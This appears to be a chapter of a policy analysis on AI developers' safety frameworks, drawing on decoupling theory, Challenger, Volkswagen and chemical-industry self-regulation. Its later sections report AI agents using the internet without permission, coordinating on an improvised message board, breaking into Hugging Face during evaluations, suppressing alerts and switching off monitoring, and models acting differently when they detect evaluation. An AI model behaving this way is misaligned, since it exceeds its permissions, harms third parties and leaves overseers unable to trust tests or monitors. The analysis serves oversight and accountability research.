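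How much the public loses when a developer splits its commitments between a binding document and a voluntary one depends on what the law would otherwise have secured. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 would have allowed the same change in a binding document, though Gallagher treats it as the danger of leaving commitments in a voluntary one. The law mainly adds a duty to follow the binding text while it stands. A developer largely escapes that duty for its most detailed promises by keeping them in the voluntary document.

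OpenAI wrote a document to meet the legal baseline and described it that way, which is minimal compliance by design in a narrow sense. It doesn't follow that either company does only the minimum in its safety work, much of which no law requires. OpenAI has also asked for a higher baseline. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security. OpenAI made the proposal after its own models had broken through another company's security, and a stricter law would bind its competitors as well.

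## Decoupling: when stated policy and practice differ

A written safety policy reduces danger only if the company follows it and its measures work. Decoupling is a lasting gap between what a company formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the intended result. A developer that promises to test every model but routinely skips the test has the first kind of gap. If it runs every test but the tests can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, it has the second. A team that misses one deadline and catches up the next month has neither, because its lapse is temporary.

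### Why organisations keep policy and work apart

The idea of decoupling comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they asked why modern organisations have so many formal departments, programmes and procedures when researchers kept finding that people ignored them in their daily work.

First, society supplies ready-made ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand. Second, an organisation that adopts them looks legitimate. This brings it money and support and helps it rebut claims of negligence, even if the new department achieves nothing. (The sociologist Lauren Edelman later studied how structures that symbolise compliance can come to count as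 compliance in court.)

Third, the adopted structures often fit the work badly. Because they are general, they may not suit a particular case, as when a government-prescribed curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. They also come from different sources and can contradict each other. Fourth, the organisation needs both the structure and the work, and every way of reconciling them has drawbacks. It loses support if it refuses the structure, and it can't deal with the outside world if it follows the structure rigidly. Admitting the mismatch destroys the credibility that the structure was meant to provide, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangement is defective.

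A decoupled organisation keeps its formal structure but does not make the work follow it. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection is a threat because it would document the mismatch between structure and work, so the organisation keeps inspections rare or ceremonial. Instead of checking, people assume that others are acting in good faith.

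Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought that staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally, and that the show of confidence may even help them. A developer might publish a framework because governments and recruits expect one, find that its procedures don't fit the release schedule, and leave safety decisions to its engineers' judgement. The engineers may judge well, but outsiders who rely on the framework would be wrong about what is protecting them.

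The theory also predicts that decoupling will be rare where outsiders can easily evaluate what an organisation produces, and Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum by this measure. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to prove that a school has produced a badly educated graduate. A frontier developer sits near both ends of the continuum, because customers find out within minutes whether a model writes good code, but hardly any can tell whether it would help someone make a weapon. On this theory, a developer's promises about performance should match its practice more closely than its promises about safety do.

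Meyer and Rowan made their argument without data of their own, but later researchers found gaps between policy and practice in companies. In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations that announced plans to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted more control over managers. Some companies bought the shares, but for others the plan remained largely symbolic.

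It is harder to show that anyone intended the gap between policy and practice. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap sometimes arose deliberately and sometimes unintentionally. So when a developer with several thousand employees breaks a promise, that is weak evidence that its leaders planned to break it.

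### A policy that nobody carries out and a policy that does not work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and neglected the more common and consequential gap between means and ends. An organisation with a means–ends gap does what it said it would do, but it is unclear whether doing so advances the goal. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to become more complex internally, to keep reforming themselves, and to divert resources from their core goals to monitoring and evaluation.

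The same policy can go unimplemented in one organization and become routine in another without serving its purpose. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities lacked the skills to carry out such a plan. Others made planning part of their routine but had trouble connecting it to their priorities.

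A developer can run every evaluation it promised even if the evaluations don't predict which models are dangerous. Suppose it releases 20 models, four of which could help a user make a weapon. It tests all 20, so a regulator who checks the records will find no breach. The test flags two of the four dangerous models and eight of the 16 harmless ones. Of the ten models that pass, two are dangerous, which is the same one-in-five proportion as among all 20.

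Under Bromley and Powell's distinction, this developer has closed the gap between policy and practice, but its means are completely decoupled from its ends. That classification depends on what the developer promised. If it promised to run certain tests, it kept its word. If it promised not to release a model that would help someone make a weapon, it broke that promise twice, and the gap is between policy and practice. A company that can choose its own wording therefore has a reason to promise activities rather than results.

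The developer may not know that its test is worthless. In practice, it wouldn't know which four models are dangerous, and catastrophes are rare, so it might see 20 releases without a catastrophe whether the test was perfect or useless. It would need other evidence, such as whether test scores match how much a model helps people in a controlled laboratory trial. How it responds after learning that the test fails matters more for judging its good faith. Carrying on with the test unchanged would be ritualism, and advertising the passes as proof of safety would be misleading.

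The two gaps also need different remedies. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to calling both "decoupling". Outsiders can close a gap between policy and practice by monitoring and punishing the organisation, whereas ineffective means are a technical problem that requires better methods. Haack and Schoeneborn are right about the remedies, because fining a company for skipped tests doesn't help if it ran every test and the tests were ineffective. A single term is still useful, though, because the two gaps look much the same from outside the company. In both cases there is a policy and the danger remains.

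Haack and Schoeneborn discuss the management scholar Frank Wijen's argument that strictly enforcing a standard may close the gap between policy and practice but make the standard's goal harder to reach. For example, an AI law that fixed a list of tests would require developers to keep running them after researchers had found better ones. California's SB 53 avoids this by letting each developer rewrite its framework, but this also lets a developer drop a test that works.

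Haack and Schoeneborn think the trade-off is too static a view, because talk can change practice. A company that publicly promises more than it does gives its critics a standard to hold it to, and may find it easier to keep the promise than to explain why it hasn't. They also cite an older objection to the theory, that a structure may lose its symbolic value once people widely know it has little effect on what anyone does. Both points suggest that decoupling is less stable where outsiders can see it.

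### When decoupling becomes fraud

Volkswagen claimed that its diesel cars met emissions limits while hiding that they broke them on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on the road, and Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year before admitting the cause. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to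 pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Volkswagen's policy and practice still differed, because the company said that its cars met the limits and they did not. But the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe protect themselves by discouraging inspection and relying on everyone's good faith, whereas Volkswagen submitted to inspection and falsified what the inspectors saw. Meyer and Rowan used cars as their example of a product that outsiders can check, which may be why vagueness would not have been enough.

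Volkswagen committed fraud because people at the company knew of the gap between laboratory and road emissions, designed software to hide it, and made false statements to officials who were entitled to the truth. The size of the gap did not make it fraud. Other makers' diesel cars also polluted far more on European roads than in the laboratory, partly because the official test was much gentler than ordinary driving. To the extent that the test was to blame, regulators had built this means–ends gap into the rule. A developer that did what Volkswagen did, but with a dangerous model, would violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, however well it had followed its framework.

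An AI evaluation can fail in much the same way without any fraud. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model might then pass a safety test and act differently in use, as Volkswagen's cars did, although no engineer programmed it to. But if the developer has evidence that this is happening and publishes the score without mentioning it, it is at least inviting readers to draw a conclusion that it has reason to doubt.

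### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care offers a test of decoupling across a whole industry. The American chemical industry's trade association started the programme in 1989, after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt six codes containing a total of more than 100 management practices.

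The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

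King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions by comparing members with other chemical companies. Economists expected a programme without penalties to attract companies that wanted its good name without doing the work. Institutional theorists expected shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice to improve members' conduct anyway. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that they studied 1,500 companies, controlled for other differences between them, and found that members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry. The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Without the comparison group, members could have cited their falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

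The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. These changes may address the criticism of the programme's design, but they don't change the finding about the earlier years.

A more serious objection is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble with their emissions were more likely to join, they might have improved slowly regardless of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect its pollution, so differences in pollution that result from these factors can be attributed to membership.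 They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate depends on the assumption that the chosen factors affect pollution only through membership, but it is in the same direction as King and Lenox's result.

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. King and Lenox had suggested that this kind of programme can spread good practice when the practice also benefits the company that adopts it.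 If that is the explanation, a voluntary AI framework should be most effective against dangers that would quickly embarrass or harm the developer, such as a model insulting the developer's customers, and least effective against dangers that fall on strangers.

None of the pollution studies shows which kind of decoupling occurred. Members may not have carried out the practices, or may have carried out all 100 without affecting their pollution. King and Lenox's title refers to the lack of sanctions, but sanctions would have helped only in the first case. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial dispute about voluntary programmes in general, with some economists finding that they reduce pollution considerably and others that they have no effect or increase it.

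*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Evidence of a gap between policy and practice may therefore have helped to close it, as Haack and Schoeneborn would expect.

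### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House, their first major set of joint promises to a government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

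In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the commitments' wording. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

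Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks in one version and none in the other. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for sharing non-public information with the government and for testing all the risks the commitment listed. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

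A company may score low on this scale because it kept quiet about what it did. As with New York City's hiring law, outsiders can't tell such a company from one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. It would also have good reason not to publish details of how it protects its model weights. Elsewhere in the industry, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not disclosed the evaluations, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

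High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even if a company's other actions contradicted them.

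The larger limitation is that the study could not detect most decoupling, and Wang and colleagues did not claim that it could. The scores measure how much public evidence each company offered that it was keeping its promises, so a company with an impressive policy that nobody follows would do well on many of the questions. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that matched the commitments.

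### The Seoul commitments and the grading of frameworks

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, including 10 of the original 16. Some had missed the Paris deadline.

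A missing framework is a broken promise, unlike a low score on the White House commitments, because companies promised at Seoul to publish one. The count is most informative up to the end of 2025, because later publications may be due more to SB 53 than to the Seoul commitments.

Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing new models in a novel way. Google has maintained that it is meeting them. Like the dispute over Deep Think, this one is about what counts as a release that triggers the promised safeguards and documents.

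SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. It applied 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve documents would have scored 52%.

At least one developer had already written down each of the practices behind the 52%, so the difference between 35% and 52% is mostly a matter of choice, at least for the larger companies. The remaining 48 points are harder to interpret, because part of the shortfall may come from criteria better suited to nuclear plants or aircraft, where engineers have decades of failure data, than to a technology whose worst accidents haven't happened.

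SaferAI graded developers' written frameworks, not whether developers follow them. A developer graded 10% could fully follow its thin framework, while one graded 35% could ignore much of its more detailed one. A better framework also gives critics more text to compare with the company's conduct, which makes gaps easier to spot. If watchdogs most often catch the companies with the most detailed frameworks, that would not show that those companies are the least reliable.

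### What voluntary promises can reveal about binding rules

Nearly all this evidence about AI comes from promises that companies could break without penalty. Laws now require similar frameworks, and whether the evidence still applies depends on why companies' practices differed from their stated policies.

Companies that broke a voluntary promise because there was no penalty may well behave differently when there is one, so the rate at which they broke promises before 2026 is a poor forecast of how often they will break the law. Companies also chose whether to join the White House commitments, and those already doing the work had the least to lose by signing, while a law also binds companies that would not have volunteered. This selection should make voluntary compliance look better than compliance with a law would, but the lack of a penalty should make it look worse, and nobody knows which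 effect is larger.

A penalty also changes what companies write. OpenAI put its legal commitments in a separate document that is vaguer than the one containing its voluntary commitments, so a high rate of compliance with the law could be partly due to promises that are easier to keep.

Vague wording causes almost the same problems in binding rules as in voluntary commitments. When two scorers who had worked on the same criteria disagreed about a quarter of the answers, Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguity in the commitments. A court would face the same difficulty with equally vague text, and a company would have more reason to exploit the vagueness. Means–ends gaps carry over completely, because an evaluation that can't identify a dangerous model still can't when the law requires the developer to run it.

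Companies' voluntary record is also evidence of what they can do. A developer that published detailed safety tests when no law required them will struggle to argue later that such tests are impractical.

The older industries suggest that a penalty needs to be paired with impartial checks on compliance. King writes that effective self-regulation depends on outside discipline, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial evaluation of members' compliance. American nuclear operators had both, and King and Lenox contrast them with the chemical companies. The nuclear industry's own association assessed plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. SB 53 has a penalty but, like Responsible Care before 2005, does not require outside verification.

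## Selective inattention: not measuring, not looking, not passing on

Where no outsider verifies compliance, a regulator learns mostly what the company has found out about itself. Selective inattention means failing to measure, look for or pass on facts that would trigger a duty. It can benefit a company under any law whose duties begin when the company learns of those facts. For example, SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never discovers an incident does not have to report it.

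Companies also miss important information for reasons unrelated to avoiding duties. Scholars and courts have separate names for the main causes of corporate ignorance, and the cause affects both blame and remedy.

### Four accounts of not knowing

Limited attention is the most innocent explanation. The management scholar William Ocasio argued in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) that a company's actions depend on which problems its decision-makers notice, and that they can attend to only a few at a time. The company's structure steers their attention through its meetings, reports and incentives. If a developer's executives see user numbers every morning and security alerts once a quarter, they will react faster to a fall in users than to a security problem, even if nobody intends this. But executives also choose what information they receive, so limited attention excuses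 a single oversight better than one that lasts for years.

Strategic ignorance is ignorance that an organisation finds useful and helps to preserve. The sociologist Linsey McGoey described it in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), a study of how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic that doctors later linked to liver failure. She found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed over who could claim to have known least about a drug's safety, because whoever knew least was hardest to blame. Strategic ignorance doesn't require an order from management, since staff may sense which questions are unwelcome.

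Wilful blindness is a narrower, legal idea, under which courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant's subsidiary had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no American patent markings, and hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a jury could find this to be wilful blindness, but that recklessness or negligence would not have been enough. A developer that merely forgot to test a model would therefore not meet the standard, though one whose manager wrote "don't run it, we know what it will show" probably would.

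The sociologist Diane Vaughan described two further processes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Structural secrecy arises when the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Each team sees only part of the problem, and reports lose detail as they move up. Normalisation of deviance happens when people accept a departure from what they expected, nothing terrible follows, and they judge the next departure against that new baseline. They may examine the evidence carefully each time, but they no longer see it as a warning.

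### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

Engineers had known for years before the Challenger accident that heat could damage the O-rings sealing the shuttle's booster joints. They first found such damage after a flight in 1981, although they had expected none. The shuttle had returned safely, and after studying the damage, they concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, with a second ring as a backup. When later flights came back with more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan found that at each step they had followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk.

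On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected much colder weather than on any earlier flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the joint was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, since a ring had also let gas through on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, then withdrew the recommendation although some of their engineers still objected. In a clear example of structural secrecy, the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

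The presidential commission that investigated the accident showed that better evidence had been available. The participants had compared only the flights on which the rings showed damage, although nobody had hidden the data from the other flights. When the commission added the flights without damage, the pattern became clear. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had ring damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

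The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer, whereas Vaughan thought that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The two explanations are compatible. Years of accepted damage help explain why the engineers lacked a decisive argument that night, and commercial pressure may explain why the managers recommended launching despite the doubt. Thiokol staff later testified that NASA had in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required them to prove that a launch was safe. That change favours launching when the evidence is too weak to prove either.

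### Would the company have looked if the answer had cost nothing?

Asking whether a company would have measured if the result had carried no penalty helps to separate selective inattention from ordinary ignorance. Two factories, for example, could both be required to report any day on which their emissions exceed a limit. At the first, a sensor fails on Monday and the manager orders a replacement that afternoon. At the second, the manager expects Thursday's reading to be over the limit and cancels the measurement. Both factories have a blank in their records, but only the second has one because of the penalty.

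Inattention is selective when a company avoids a measurement because of the consequences of the result. A company that skips an expensive test may just be saving money, in which case it would skip the test even if the result had no consequences. Neglect can also become selective over time. If a factory leaves a safety sensor broken for six months but repairs the one that controls product quality within a day, its manager starts to resemble one who cancelled the measurement to avoid the result.

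Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company's measurements go missing when bad results are likely. Yingfei Mu, Edward Rubin and Eric Zou did this for American air pollution monitors in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021). Local governments run the monitors and also issue public alerts when they expect bad air, so the researchers could check whether more samples were missing on alert days. A monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Random equipment failures shouldn't be more frequent on alert days, although heat or smoke could damage some monitors on those days.

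Many monitors under the federal Clean Air Act sample the air only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used satellite measurements of particles in the air to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the same places. Because the cycle lasts six days, sampling falls equally often on every day of the week, so weekly patterns in pollution can't explain a difference. He found that pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was wider during periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped to coordinate the reductions.

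An average of 1.6% is small, and the polluters in Zou's study had not avoided measuring anything, because the federal government set the monitoring schedule. His result concerns a related form of selective inattention, in which people know when nobody is measuring and the measured days stop representing the rest. The official record then makes the air look cleaner than it is. AI developers tend to concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, on dates they choose, so the tests may reveal little about the months when the company trains the model and uses it internally.

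### Why findings may lean towards "not crossed"

Developers judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and crossing one triggers burdensome duties, so one would expect them to classify doubtful cases as "not crossed" more often than the evidence warrants.

This can happen even if the developer estimates the danger honestly. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Declaring the threshold crossed costs the developer C, the price of the duties, whether or not the declaration is correct. Staying silent costs it L, in lawsuits and lost customers, if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that minimises its own expected costs makes the declaration only if pL is greater than C, or

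p > C / L

Suppose L is $100 million and the harm to everyone, including the developer, would be $2 billion. The required probability then depends heavily on what the threshold triggers.

| Duty that the threshold triggers | Cost to the developer | Developer declares it crossed if the probability exceeds | The public would want a declaration above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on the model's answers | $10 million | 10% | 0.5% |
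| A short delay | $90 million | 90% | 4.5% |
| A long pause | $200 million | It never does | 10% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Developers should be willing to act on slight evidence when the duties are cheap and demand near-certainty when they are expensive. Self-interest can also distort p itself, for example if testers stop looking for better ways to draw out a model's abilities once it scores below the line.

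Holden Karnofsky, a senior insider at Anthropic, described this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the policy's earlier version, the company would have had to pause or slow down if its models crossed the next thresholds before strong enough safeguards were ready. These thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development or doing something close to it.

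Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have severely damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky had an interest in this argument. He had pushed for about a year to change the policy and led the work on its replacement, which dropped the commitment to pause, and he gives the pressure he describes as one of his reasons for the change. But he was also admitting a weakness in his own company's risk assessments, which makes his account somewhat more credible. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications, but it reports the company's reasoning and adds no separate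 evidence. Karnofsky's assurance that nobody made an unreasonable decision is harder to rely on, because people under that kind of pressure have difficulty noticing its effect and outsiders have not seen the decisions.

Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the consequences of a bad finding. The new policy calls for Anthropic to publish reports on how much risk its models pose, whatever the level, and he expects people to write these more honestly when a bad conclusion doesn't force a pause. In the formula, this lowers C. The drawback is that an honest finding of high risk then obliges the company to do less. If someone who wouldn't face the consequences measured the risk, the company could avoid that trade-off. Karnofsky also welcomes the policy's move towards external review, though he calls it experimental.

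### Ratings without proof

Developers have also declared thresholds crossed, or acted as if they were, without proof. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger security and misuse safeguards because, Karnofsky writes, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

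OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity is a clearer case, because OpenAI explained its reasoning. It had divided the capability into three skills and tested each separately: finding serious security flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the required score on all three tests, while earlier models had missed it on at least one. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, was too inconsistent.

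OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, since the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and less clutter than real ones. It still gave the model the High rating, reasoning that it could no longer rule the capability out. It could have cited the tests' limits, called the evidence inconclusive and rated the model lower. OpenAI had also run only 34 of the 40 challenges in one of the tests, which it blamed on technical difficulties, but it gained nothing from the missing results because it gave the model the higher rating anyway.

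The developer's formula suggests a less flattering reading. OpenAI could meet most of the duties attached to a High rating and still release the model, and it released the model the same day. It resolved its doubt about the model's long-range autonomy the other way, and that doubt concerned safeguards it was not ready to demonstrate. Two ratings are far too few to establish a pattern, but both are consistent with the formula.

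Astra is a harder case for the sceptic. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that this unreleased model had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. So OpenAI was willing to act on doubt even when doing so was burdensome.

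But the announcement came in unusual circumstances, less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. L was especially high then, because the company would have suffered great damage if critics had later found that a model was underrated. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, so it had some control over how burdensome the rating would be.

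These cases show that developers sometimes find a threshold crossed even when they have room to deny it. They don't show how often developers deny it instead, because precautionary ratings are public, but outsiders can't tell which of the other models should have received one.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. The main facts about who noticed what come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report.

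| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and one using an improvised message board | Leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
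| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | It made repairs and resumed the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A second OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated, and the next day connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | |

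The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not know about it for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The May observation looks like structural secrecy, because one team had information that the people running the July response lacked. The failure after the 27 June alert was different, because the alert reached people with the authority to act, who found its cause and judged it tolerable. That could be an early stage of normalised deviance, but a single decision can't establish it. The shuttle engineers accepted damage repeatedly over several years and recorded their reasons. No public record shows whether OpenAI's on-call staff had seen similar behaviour before, or what they weighed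 against stopping.

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI avoided learning about the problem. The company's monitoring tools raised alerts, but acting on them would have meant interrupting tests of an unreleased model. To find out whether the prospect of interrupting the tests influenced the staff, an investigator could check how they had handled similar alerts in work that wasn't urgent.

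OpenAI had acknowledged a related gap in February, when it said that it monitored the internal use of its models only after the fact. This weakens its defence, because limited attention is a poor explanation for a problem the company already knew about, though OpenAI may have been working on faster monitoring in the meantime.

Independent investigators did not examine the missed signals in May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and METR praised OpenAI for the precedent. For the earlier months, the public depends on OpenAI's own account, though that account is unflattering to the company.

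These dates also show how much a reporting deadline depends on when the duty to report begins. Suppose a law had covered the incident and given OpenAI 15 days to report it. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August. Counted from the June alert, on the view that OpenAI should have understood the alert, it would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. Lawmakers often write "knew or should have known" into statutes for this reason. SB 53 probably did not cover the incident at all, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

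Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed a series of breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta reported in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that one company's embarrassment prompted others to check their records or to publish what they already knew, but outsiders can't tell which. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

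A monitor can also fail because the model interferes with it. According to the Associated Press, citing California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In such a case the company did not stop the monitoring itself, but once it knows that its agents can do this, it can no longer treat an absence of alerts as evidence that nothing is happening.

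### Had the model already reached Critical?

The attack was also an unplanned test of what the models could do against a company with real defences. In its framework, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had already reached the Critical level.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

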